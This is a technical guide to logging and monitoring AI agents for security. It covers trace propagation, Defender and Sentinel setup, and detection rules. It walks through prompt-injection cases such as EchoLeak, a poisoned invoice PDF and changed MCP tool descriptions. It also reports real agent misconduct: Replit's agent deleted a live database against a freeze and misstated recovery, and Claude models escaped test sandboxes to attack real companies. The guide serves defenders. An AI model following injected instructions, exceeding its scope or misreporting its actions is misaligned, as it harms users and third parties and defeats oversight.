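The Model Context Protocol project has settled where this value goes in an MCP request. Its proposal SEP-414, now final, reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in the request's `_meta` field. According to *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, a change note for an MCP software kit, the project merged the proposal for the specification released on July 28, 2026. The value goes inside the message because some connectors run as local programs and receive no HTTP headers. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which links code editors to agents, would reserve the same names so that a trace could begin in the editor.

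The MCP proposal only sets the names to use when software chooses to send a trace. DZone overstates it by saying that the specification requires an agent to add this information to each tool call. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, which documents the project's Ruby kit, says the values will arrive unchanged but leaves the developer to connect them to a tracing system. Langfuse, a monitoring vendor, says that the agent and the connector produce separate traces by default. A team should therefore run a test session and check that the same trace ID appears in both logs. It should run the same test on the A2A message to the payments agent, which the MCP proposal does not cover.

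A trace identifier helps an analyst find records but doesn't prove who made them. Any program that receives one, including a corrupted connector, can drop it, replace it or attach it to unrelated work. The payments agent should therefore never treat a valid-looking identifier as evidence that Dana authorised a transfer.

Tracing was developed to find slow or broken software, and many systems keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for measuring speed, but an attack may consist of a single call, so security records should be exempt from sampling. The `baggage` setting also needs attention because it carries extra labels along with the trace. If a developer puts Dana's name or a customer number there, every outside connector in the chain may receive it.

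### The unfinished OpenTelemetry conventions

Most tracing tools for agents build on OpenTelemetry, an open project that gives programs a common way to report what they do. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for what programs report. Without them, according to OpenObserve's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions practical guide*, three pieces of software might call the same field `model`, `llm_model_name` and `openai.request.model`, and no single search would find all three.

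OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover model calls, creating and running agents, and tool use. Its MCP conventions add fields such as `mcp.method.name`, which records the kind of request. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* also lists fields for the protocol version and the address of any resource the agent reads. A tool's name goes in `gen_ai.tool.name` even when the tool comes through MCP. OpenObserve warns against using `mcp.tool.name`, which looks right but isn't in the convention.

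The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are not yet stable. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its AI and MCP conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked as in development, and had made no official release by August 21. In October, *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* (Fngi, 2026), part of a Chinese-language series on monitoring agents, reported that the conventions were still unstable and that the standard for describing how several agents work together was less mature than the one for single model calls.

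Fngi points out that when an update renames a field, a dashboard that depends on the old name can lose data without showing an error. The same change would silently disable a detection rule that relies on the old name. Fngi recommends treating field names as a versioned contract, converting them to one set of names as the logs leave the agent, and checking regularly that the expected data still arrives. A security team can also run a harmless test session each day that should trigger a known rule, and raise an alert if it doesn't.

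Coverage also varies by framework, the software kit a developer uses to build an agent. Koog's *McpAttributes* covers tool calls and sessions but not yet resources and prompts, the other things an MCP server can supply. Engineers have to adapt the conventions to each framework and keep up with its changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes testing a team of AI agents on this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the resulting code.

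### A worked deployment with Microsoft's tools

In *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, Scalzi (2026), writing for the security consultancy Compass Security, describes how to set up monitoring with Microsoft's products. The setup has three main parts: Agent 365, which registers and manages agents; Defender, which inspects their activity and raises alerts; and Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM.

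Defender covers agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry or Copilot Agent Builder. It also covers other vendors' agents if their developers used the Agent 365 software kit, and some coding and desktop agents on users' machines. It does not treat Microsoft 365 Copilot or Security Copilot as the company's own agents, since Microsoft operates them. Their activity goes to Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, and a separate feed can bring it into Sentinel.

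The settings for cloud agents are on the "Security for AI" page. Scalzi recommends always connecting Agent 365 and the Microsoft 365 log feed. According to Microsoft's documentation, the feed supplies the detailed records of what agents did. Without it, a company may receive an alert but have too little information to investigate.

A third setting covers Copilot Studio. When it is on, Defender inspects each tool call before the agent runs it. If the call looks suspicious, Defender blocks it and raises an alert. Instead of Defender, a company can use another vendor's monitor or write its own, and Copilot Studio will send planned actions there.

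Defender's real-time protection starts with a rule in audit mode, which records a detection and lets the action continue. Scalzi suggests adding a rule in block mode for all agents with every protection active. For local agents, Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode to see how accurate the detections are. Starting in audit mode seems better for most agents, because neither source gives the share of harmless calls that block mode would stop. But an attack detected in audit mode still succeeds, so somebody has to read the alerts during the trial. For an agent that can move money, a few days of wrongly blocked calls may be a smaller risk than a successful attack.

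### Watching coding agents through hooks

Local agents need separate settings. `AiAgentProtection` uses hooks that run when the user submits a prompt, before a tool runs, and after it returns. Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent that opens a project's documentation and finds hidden instructions to send a file of secrets to an outside address. Defender can detect the instructions in the tool's response and stop the agent before it acts. `AiAgentNetworkInspection` covers agents without hooks by examining their network requests.

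Runtime protection covers far fewer agents than the inventory does. Scalzi lists four: Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. A team might therefore find Cursor or OpenClaw on a laptop and still have no record of its prompts. Even for supported agents, Microsoft describes scanning for prompt injection and recording each detection, rather than logging every call. If the scan misses an injection, the team will need the agent's own log to reconstruct it.

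The local protection is also still a preview for Windows. Microsoft says it works only on machines set to receive Beta updates, with Defender Antivirus in active mode. Scalzi advises testing on a few devices first. He warns that the ready-made policy in Intune, Microsoft's device management tool, switches on only hook inspection, and that network inspection needs a separate script.

Scalzi says the features for cloud agents may also require an Agent 365 add-on or Microsoft's E7 plan. Bregman says discovery and runtime protection on devices require Defender for Endpoint P2 or higher.

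### Where the records end up in Sentinel

Microsoft divides the resulting records among several tables:

| Table | Contents | Use in Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| `UnifiedAgentObservability` | Prompts, session and agent identifiers, tool calls with arguments and responses, errors | Rebuild the session and find the call that returned the false account |
| `CloudAppEvents` | Verdicts from Microsoft's prompt filters, such as a suspected injection | See whether a filter flagged the text in the PDF |
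| `CopilotActivity` | Use of Microsoft's own Copilot assistants | Check whether anyone opened the same email with Copilot |
| `SecurityAlert`, `SecurityIncident` | Alerts and the incidents that group them | Find related alerts from mail or identity systems |

A sixth table, `AgentsInfo`, holds the inventory and is available through Advanced Hunting, Defender's search tool. The first table matters most for the four threats in this reference, since a filter verdict only shows whether some text looked malicious. Microsoft suggests using the first table to find calls to tools that an agent has not used before and sudden rises in denied requests. Microsoft does not mention approvals or the credential behind each call in its description of the table, so a company should check a real record before relying on it for either.

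Microsoft can also collect records from its competitors' platforms. Stanford (2026) says in *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* that Agent 365 can show what a connected agent was asked, what it did, which models, tools or other agents it called, and whether it succeeded, but only on some platforms. Agents on the wider list of platforms, which includes Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, get at least an inventory entry and, by the end of December, an identity in Microsoft's directory.

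Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source toolkit for building agents, adds the current OpenTelemetry trace to each MCP request, so a company can follow a call into the connector wherever it stores the records. Code from Docker, which makes developer tools and agent software, also passes the trace along and records the MCP method, tool name and session, according to pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026). These records follow the shared conventions and don't tie a company to one SIEM, but the company's engineers must collect them and write the detection rules, whereas Microsoft's customers get ready-made tables and alerts, with gaps for agents Microsoft doesn't support.

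### Full content or metadata

A log can hold the full text of prompts, arguments and results, or only metadata: which agent called which tool, when, for whom and with what outcome. Metadata would show that Dana's agent emailed an attachment to a new address, while the full text would also show that the attachment was the supply contract and that the PDF contained an instruction to send it. Full text is clearly more useful for investigating an incident, and a later section covers how much it improves detection in tests.

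Many tools don't record content by default. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, notes that OpenTelemetry's add-on for OpenAI's software reports model calls automatically but needs a separate setting to capture prompts and answers. The equivalent setting in Defender is "Prompt evidence collection", which Scalzi recommends turning on. A team that doesn't check these settings may discover during its first incident that it has kept only the names and times.

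Keeping everything is risky because an agent's log collects whatever the agent reads. It will contain customers' details and employees' questions about their health or pay, from systems with much tighter access rules than the SIEM. It can also contain passwords. When the agent in Fishbein's review copied a Mac's whole password store to read one token, a log of full results could have exposed those secrets to every analyst.

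Redaction software can remove known kinds of secret, and it should run before the record leaves the agent's machine. Scalzi mentions Microsoft's assurance that Defender redacts sensitive information in prompts, but seems somewhat doubtful. A team can test the redaction by passing a fake password and a fake card number through an agent and searching the logs for both.

Redaction can also destroy evidence. If it removes every bank account number, nobody can tell that the connector returned the wrong one. One solution is to replace each number with a keyed hash, a value computed from the number and a secret key. The same account number always produces the same hash, so an analyst can tell that the connector's number differs from the database's without seeing either. An ordinary hash would be unsafe because somebody could hash every possible account number and look for a match.

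The storage needed depends heavily on how the team logs content. If a session has 20 tool calls and each adds 5 kilobytes of text, recording each piece once takes 100 kilobytes. But the runtime usually resends the entire conversation to the model at every step, so recording each full request takes 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050 kilobytes. At 20,000 sessions a day, the first method takes 2 gigabytes daily and the second takes 21. Logging only what is new at each step loses nothing, provided the records keep their order and the runtime logs any text it dropped or summarised.

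Most companies would do well to keep metadata for every session for a long time, and content for a shorter time in a separate store that few people can open. If a session triggers an alert, its content should be kept longer. Fngi recommends a similar separation within OpenTelemetry, with content in events rather than in the labels attached to each span.

How long to keep records depends on the attack. A malicious connector update may follow months of good behaviour, and the analyst will want to see the tool's earlier definition. In *Ignite 2026* (2026), Microsoft announced 90 days of built-in retention for Defender data, in preview, which may be too short to capture that definition. Some firms have less choice about retention. *Control 3.9*, judeper's guide to governing agents at US financial firms, ties agent monitoring to securities record-keeping rules, including those on write-once storage.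 Privacy law can require shorter retention, particularly where prompts reveal what individual employees have been doing, so the legal team should agree the periods before collection starts.

### Protecting the logs from the agents

A local agent runs with its user's privileges, so it can change any log or settings file that the user can change. It could do this without intending to hide anything, for example if a coding agent deletes its own history while clearing a full disk. Microsoft's tamper protection prevents unauthorised changes to the runtime protection setting, which keeps an agent from switching off Defender's inspection, but it doesn't protect a log file in the user's own folder.

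The simplest protection is to send each record to another system as soon as it is created, using an account that can add records but cannot read, change or delete them. The agent should have no access to that account. For a tool call that changes something, the runtime should send one record before the call and another after it. If a hijacked agent then damages the machine, the other system already has a record of the request that caused the damage.

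A hash chain makes later changes to records visible. Each record *r*ᵢ gets a fingerprint *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ), computed from the record and the previous fingerprint, so altering record 50 changes its fingerprint and every one after it. But an attacker who can rewrite the whole file can recompute the chain, and deleting the last ten records leaves a chain that still looks valid. The system should therefore regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a place the agent can't reach. Even then, checking the chain won't detect a record that was false when it was written.

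For that reason the runtime, not the model, should write the log. Microsoft's event format has a column for an agent's "thought process", which can give an analyst a useful lead. But in the fraud, Dana's agent honestly but mistakenly reported that the account matched, and a hijacked agent may produce a reassuring explanation for whatever it has done. The calls themselves, checked against the mail server and the payment system, are much better evidence.

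Missing records should also trigger alerts. If the mail server shows that the agent's token sent a message but the runtime log has no matching call, either the logging has failed or something else is using the token. Numbering each agent's records in sequence makes gaps easier to detect, because a jump from 211 to 214 shows that two are missing.

Some agents also have access to the log store. Microsoft recommends monitoring `query_lake` and `RunAdvancedHuntingQuery`, tools that let an agent search security data, and reviewing exactly what the agent searched for. An agent that helps analysts will read attackers' text in those records, including any prompt injection that worked on the agent being logged. It should have read-only access, no tools for sending data outside the company, and no ability to close alerts about itself.

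## Detecting unauthorised tool calls

A tool call in an agent's log can be wrong in three ways. The agent may lack permission, as when Dana's invoice agent tries to edit a supplier's record through a read-only service account. It may have permission but no good reason to make the call, as when it searches her mailbox for last year's contracts while handling an invoice. Or it may use the right tool with the wrong arguments, such as the wrong bank account for a legitimate payment.

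Access control blocks only the calls an agent lacks permission to make. The service behind a tool checks the agent's credential, the requested action and the record involved, but not what the user asked the agent to do. A mail server therefore makes the same access decision about a search for contracts whether the user asked for them or hidden text in a stranger's PDF prompted the search.

A company can narrow the gap by following Microsoft's advice to give agents only the privileges a task needs and remove them after each use. If the invoice agent could read only mail from suppliers, its search for internal contracts would fail. But it still has to send email and request payments to do its job, and an attacker can do plenty of damage with those two tools. The remaining checks, listed below roughly in order of cost, cover calls that access control allows.

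### Lists of tools and limits on arguments

The simplest check compares the name of each tool the agent calls with a list of tools expected for that kind of task. The list for a supplier invoice might contain mailbox search, supplier lookup, payment requests and email. If the agent creates a mail-forwarding rule, the check raises an alert, even though Dana's token permits it. The software should choose the list from Dana's request before the agent reads any outside content, because otherwise text in an invoice could influence the choice.

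A tool list misses any attack that uses only the listed tools. It also raises false alarms when people ask for something unusual or vague. "Sort out the Harlow Paper account", for example, could reasonably need almost any tool in the company. The check works much better for an agent that does a few repetitive jobs than for a coding agent, whose command shell can do nearly anything under one tool name.

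Limits on arguments take more work because somebody has to write rules for each tool. The company might allow email only to addresses it already deals with, payments only to the account on file, and deletions only in a test database. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends similar checks on a model's output, including a list of approved web domains, a scan for passwords and personal data, and a flag for unusually long answers to short prompts.

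These rules catch a payment to the wrong bank account if they check the account against a trustworthy record. In the earlier fraud, a rule that relied on the compromised connector for that record would have allowed the payment. Limits on destinations also miss confidential material sent to an approved address. Most false alarms come from ordinary business changes, such as a new supplier or an existing one changing banks.

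### Sequence rules

Some calls look harmless until an analyst sees the calls that came before them. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison calls a system a "lethal trifecta" if it combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A SIEM can apply this idea to a session with a rule that flags call *k* if *k* sends something outside the company, an earlier call *i* brought in text from an outsider, and an earlier call *j* read private data. The order of *i* and *j* doesn't matter, because the results of both are in the model's context by the time it makes call *k*.

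Dana's harmless session meets all three conditions because the agent read a supplier's email, looked up a confidential record and replied to the supplier. A rule based only on these conditions would fire on nearly every invoice.

A narrower version of the rule fires only if the outgoing message contains something from the private read, such as an attached file or a matching passage. This removes most false alarms, but not those caused by legitimate sharing, such as when someone asks an agent to send a supplier its contract. The rule will also miss a contract that the agent has summarised in its own words, and a theft that spans two sessions unless the SIEM links them. A sequence rule about outgoing data cannot detect deletion, because deletion sends nothing out.

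### Comparing each call with the request

Another check, which takes more compute, is whether the original request explains the call. Usually a second model judges this from the user's request and the agent's proposed action. Claude Code's auto mode, described earlier, works along these lines. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the mode's classifier evaluates each proposed action that no explicit rule already allows. If the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and may try something else.

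This comparison can catch calls that no rule covers. It works less well when a request is vague enough to explain almost any call, or when a reasonable action contains a wrong detail. A second model can check that paying an invoice fits Dana's request, but it can't detect a false account number unless it has the real one. False alarms come from sensible steps that the user didn't mention, such as looking up a contract to check the agreed price. The later section on automated detectors covers the error rates of such models.

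### Human approval

Microsoft describes asking the user to confirm risky actions as the last line of defence against an attack. Users can compare an action with what they intended, which no rule can do. But a false report from the agent can mislead them, and frequent prompts cause the approval fatigue described earlier. Nearly all prompts concern harmless actions, so approval is best kept for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying a new account or deleting records.

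The runtime has to enforce the approval by holding the call until somebody approves or rejects it, because telling the model to ask first is a much weaker measure. The runtime should also show the actual arguments, with the account on file beside the account in the request, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

### Six calls, line by line

In this invented session, an attacker has taken over a genuine mailbox at Harlow Paper and sent an invoice with hidden instructions in the PDF. Dana asks her agent to deal with the invoice. The company is still trying out its checks, so they only record alerts. Its only approval rule covers payments above £10,000.

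| Line | Tool and arguments | Result | What fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_mail`: from Harlow Paper, today | One email with a PDF | Nothing |
| 2 | `get_supplier`: Harlow Paper | Approved, account ending 5517 | Nothing |
| 3 | `update_supplier`: account ending 0932 | Denied | Access control, tool list, request comparison |
| 4 | `search_mail`: "supply contract" | Two files | Request comparison |
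| 5 | `request_payment`: £4,820 to account ending 0932 | Accepted | Argument limit |
| 6 | `send_mail`: usual Harlow Paper address, two files attached | Sent | Sequence rule, request comparison |

The first two calls are the same as they would be in a harmless session. The attacker's text enters at line 1, but none of these checks examines it.

The database refuses the change at line 3 because the service account has read-only access. Updating a supplier also isn't on the invoice list, and Dana's request doesn't call for it. This line is the easiest to detect, but also the easiest to dismiss because the attempt failed. An analyst who closes the alert will miss a payment and a theft of documents.

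The call on line 4 uses a listed tool on a mailbox the agent is allowed to search, and nothing leaves the company, so only the comparison raises an alert. The alert is weak, because a careful accounts clerk might well check the contract before paying.

Only the argument limit fires at line 5, because the account differs from the one at line 2. The comparison passes line 5 because Dana asked for the invoice to be paid. The sequence rule doesn't fire because the message goes to the company's own payments agent, and the amount is too small to trigger the approval rule. Requests passed between agents need further checks, which a later section covers.

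The destination limit allows the message at line 6 because the company has used that address for years. The sequence rule fires because the attachments came from the private search at line 4, after outside text had entered at line 1. The comparison also fires because an invoice reply doesn't need two contracts attached.

Once the trial ends, the company could reasonably block calls like those at lines 5 and 6 and use the alert at line 4 only as context. It should also require approval for any payment to an account that isn't on file, whatever the amount.

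### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the best-documented case of an attacker's text steering a widely used assistant. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using its user's emails and files. Aim Labs, a security vendor's research team, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft. Ravia (2025) presents the team's account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

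An outsider could extract confidential details through Copilot just by emailing one of its users. When the recipient later asked Copilot about their work, it could retrieve that email along with internal files. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The chat window fetched the image automatically, which sent the details out without the user clicking anything.

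Reddy and Gujral describe three defences that failed. A classifier did not recognise the email as an injection, and a filter did not remove the link from the answer. The third defence restricted the chat window to loading images from listed sites, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.

Most of the checks in this section would have missed this leak. Copilot had no tool for sending email, and retrieving messages was part of its normal work. A destination rule would have allowed a request to an approved Microsoft address, and there was no action for the user to approve. A sequence rule could have caught the leak, but only if it treated a link or image in an answer as an external send. Such rules should cover every way data can leave, even if the agent's developer doesn't call it a tool.

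Reddy and Gujral worked from public data and do not report what Copilot logged during the attack. Copilot's ordinary audit trail may not have been enough to reconstruct the attack. According to CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), an audit row shows that a conversation took place and which files it touched, but not the wording. Microsoft lists a field for prompts and responses, so it is worth checking what that field contains in a real record. A separate flaw could leave a file's name out of the record, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025).

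An investigator would need the full answer with its links intact, and a list of everything Copilot retrieved. The list would be necessary because the attacker's instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public in June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in real attacks. Reddy and Gujral say that later changes to Copilot remove certain links and embedded images from external content. Microsoft (2025) describes a broader policy of using fixed rules to block known ways of sending data out, alongside classifiers that estimate whether text is malicious.

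Fixed rules seem more dependable than scanning. Reddy and Gujral expect that strict limits on what the chat window may load would stop the final leak, and that scanning outgoing data would miss it. However, they ran no experiments, and the limits would work only if no approved service relays requests elsewhere.

### The Replit deletion

The Replit deletion involved no attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

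Access control did not stop the deletion, because the agent evidently had access to the live database. The freeze and the instruction to show changes first did not stop it either. An argument limit could have stopped it by blocking any deletion in a live database during a freeze. Comparing the call with the user's request should also have flagged it, since the user had explicitly forbidden it.

The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked" and that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database, but he recovered it anyway. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer about the rollback or did not know what was possible. The agent's explanation of why it deleted the data deserves the same caution, and the database log is a better guide to what a team can still recover.

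Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollback, a planning mode that doesn't change code, and automatic separation of development and live databases. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the separation should "prevent this categorically". If the agent's credential works only on the development copy, a command to delete live data exceeds its permissions, and access control can refuse it. Where a company can restrict access in this way, doing so is better than relying on a detection rule.

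### Claude models in real companies' systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. The model was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

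Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model attacked real systems. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

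Anthropic did not notice its three incidents at the time. It began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident described earlier, and found all three the next day. The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on July 27.

The fourth incident took longer to find. Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs, so it found the incident only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine in January. The model had made its own target unreachable, tried to abandon the task and found that the command to do so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. An alert for repeated failed attempts to stop would be easy to build, and here it would have led someone to a broken test.

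The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the activity. However, PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its package, automatically removed the package within about an hour. Sophos's statement that existing detections caught the activity is therefore true of PyPI but not of all the incidents.

A simple destination rule would have worked, because these tests were supposed to have no internet access and any contact with a public address was a violation. Anthropic later used this idea to search roughly 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million matching transcripts (about 2%) more closely. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

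If the same rule had been running live, it would have given Anthropic much more warning with Mythos 5 than with Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package around its 1,400th. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company at action 1,816 and began downloading users' email addresses 25 actions later. A person reading alerts during the day might have stopped Mythos 5 before it published the package, but stopping Opus 4.7 before the downloads began would have required an automatic block.

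A similar case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows how much sooner live monitoring can help. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access, so a rule against all outside traffic would have been useless. On July 28, network monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

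The activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security software, and AISI says that monitoring designed for the tests could have caught the activity sooner. AISI found actions beyond the test's scope in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Whether a monitor needs to know the cause

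AISI's staff were right to stop the runs before they knew why the agent had acted as it did, because a deletion in a live database does the same damage whether an attacker planted an instruction, the model made a mistake, or the test had a fault. A limit on the tool call's arguments can block the deletion in all three cases.

Finding the cause of an incident can take weeks. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, largely because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic now says it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. It still has not traced the biased reasoning to a single root cause.

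Trying to infer the cause from an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse. Anthropic ran an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

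Reading an agent's reasoning can sometimes help a monitor detect harm. The same monitor would have flagged the incident with the unreleased research model mainly because the model's reasoning described the harm, which was not clear from its tool calls alone. Running the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and raising an alert if either run flags a problem would have caught both cases. It would also cost about twice as much and raise more false alarms.

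A monitor needs information about what the agent is allowed to do. In Anthropic's test on the first three incidents, auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's session looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block. Anthropic's cyberattack classifiers, by contrast, flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet, because the whole exercise consisted of hacking. They would have ended the sessions, but they could not distinguish the permitted target from someone else's server.

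Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts after tests finished. It now runs a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the tool call executes, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to state the permitted targets and actions in the prompt and to give the monitor the same information.

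Stating the scope in the prompt is not enough to keep an agent within it. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 session with a reminder to use only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The monitor avoids this problem if it receives the scope again with every call.

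Once the call has been stopped, its cause determines the repair. McKerchar, at Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the OpenAI incident was more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker, and that Anthropic's disclosure holds the same lessons. Searching those transcripts for a malicious email would have wasted time while the connection stayed open. After an attack like EchoLeak, the opposite mistake is to blame the model and leave the attacker's email in the mailbox, where the agent can retrieve it again when somebody asks a question.

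## Detecting abuse of MCP connectors

An agent's information about what a connector can do comes from the connector itself. When the agent's runtime connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the format of its inputs. This text enters the model's context alongside the company's own instructions.

A connector's publisher can do harm through the connector's tool descriptions or its code. A tool's description can steer the model for the whole session, even if the model never calls that tool. The code can do anything the connector's credentials allow, while the model receives only the result the code returns. Many connectors also run on the user's computer, usually with the user's file permissions.

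The latest MCP specification, from July 2026, requires each web request to carry the method and the tool's name in its headers, so a gateway can log them without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also removes the protocol's session identifier. A SIEM search that groups calls by that identifier will miss agents on the new version, so it should use the trace ID described earlier or the runtime's own session number instead.

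### Five forms of abuse and their traces

| Form of abuse | What goes wrong | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | A tool's description or output contains hidden instructions to the agent | An extra call, or a changed argument, that the task does not explain |
| Definition changed after approval | The publisher rewrites a description that the company has already reviewed | The definition's fingerprint no longer matches the approved one |
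| Influence on another connector's tools | One connector's description changes how the agent uses a trusted tool | The trusted tool receives the wrong recipient, file or amount |
| Malicious or compromised package | The connector's code does something its description does not mention | An unapproved server or version, or data going to a new destination |
| Token misuse | A service accepts or forwards a token meant for a different service | The token's intended recipient differs from the service that received it |

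One attack can leave several of these traces. For example, a publisher might change an approved description so that it poisons the agent's use of another publisher's tool, which would leave the traces in the first three rows. The traces appear in different logs, so a team that collects only the runtime's records will miss some attacks completely.

### Fingerprints and the connector inventory

The inventory entry for a connector should list its publisher, package name or web address, approved version, start command (if it runs locally), credential and the person responsible. It should also hold an approved fingerprint of each tool's definition, computed from the tool's name, description and input format, always in the same order. Each time the runtime or gateway fetches the tool list, it should recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the approved values before passing the definitions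 to the model. A tool with no approved fingerprint is new and needs the same review as a changed one.

A check for changes to a tool description has to use the copy that the agent received. A weekly scan from another machine would miss a description that changed and changed back between scans. The July specification also lets clients cache a tool list for a period that the server sets, so two agents can be using different versions of a description at the same time. The log should therefore record when each agent last fetched the list.

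Publishers will sometimes correct a spelling mistake or explain an input more clearly, and each edit will trigger an alert. The analyst needs to compare the old and new text side by side, which takes a minute or two for a short description. If the agent can move money or send mail outside the company, the runtime should block the changed tool until somebody has read the new description. An alert is probably enough for a connector that only looks up public information and doesn't share a session with anything sensitive.

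A matching fingerprint proves only that the definition is the one the company approved. It will still match if the description was poisoned before approval, or if the publisher has since changed the code but not the description. For a local connector, the team can also fingerprint the package's files. It cannot do this for a connector that runs on the publisher's servers, so it has to compare what the connector reports with the records of other systems.

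### Microsoft's invoice scenario

In June 2026, Microsoft's incident response team published an illustrative scenario in which a changed description leads to a data leak. Microsoft, which sells the controls it recommends, says the techniques in the scenario have been used against agents at a growing range of companies in 2026, but it identifies no victim.

A finance team builds an agent to help analysts with supplier invoices. The agent has three connections: a database of approved suppliers, an Outlook mailbox and an outside company's "invoice enrichment" connector, which checks bank details against a reference database. The team's service owner approves the outside connector without a separate security review.

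Later, a developer at the outside company changes the tool's description, but not its name or the summary that users see. The developer adds instructions, hidden among formatting advice, to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the next bank check. An analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent collects the invoices, sends the summary to the connector and receives a plausible answer, so the analyst sees nothing wrong.

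Microsoft maps its own products to the stages of the attack. The table below shows where ordinary logs could have helped.

| Stage | What happens | Record that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered description | The tool's instructions change under the same name | The runtime or gateway log shows a new fingerprint |
| Silent acceptance | The agent uses the new text without a review | The inventory has no approval for that fingerprint |
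| Collection | A question about one supplier leads to a search for thirty invoices | The runtime and database logs show a search much wider than the question |
| Sending | The invoice summary goes out with the bank check | The full arguments show an unfamiliar parameter and far more text than usual |
| Leak | The connector's server passes the summary to the attacker | The company has no record, because this happens on the publisher's server |

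The fingerprint check needs the fewest resources and is the only one of these checks that works before the agent has touched any data. Access control would allow the search at the collection stage, so to detect abuse there, a team would have to compare the search with the question the agent was asked, or know that this agent rarely retrieves so many invoices for one supplier.

The sending stage is the last chance to stop the leak. The runtime could reject any parameter that is not in the approved input format, and a scan of outgoing data could recognise the invoice details. Microsoft recommends its own data loss prevention product for the scan. A metadata-only log would show a normal call to an approved connector at the usual point in the task.

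Microsoft also suggests watching for agents contacting new outside addresses. This would probably not have helped here, because the agent contacted only the approved connector, and the attacker's address appeared one step later, on somebody else's network. Alerts on new addresses work better when the connector runs on the company's own machines.

### The extra recipient in postmark-mcp

Attacks using connectors had been limited to demonstrations until September 2025, when a real case appeared. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, publishes an official connector on GitHub. A developer copied that code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, where it looked like Postmark's own work.

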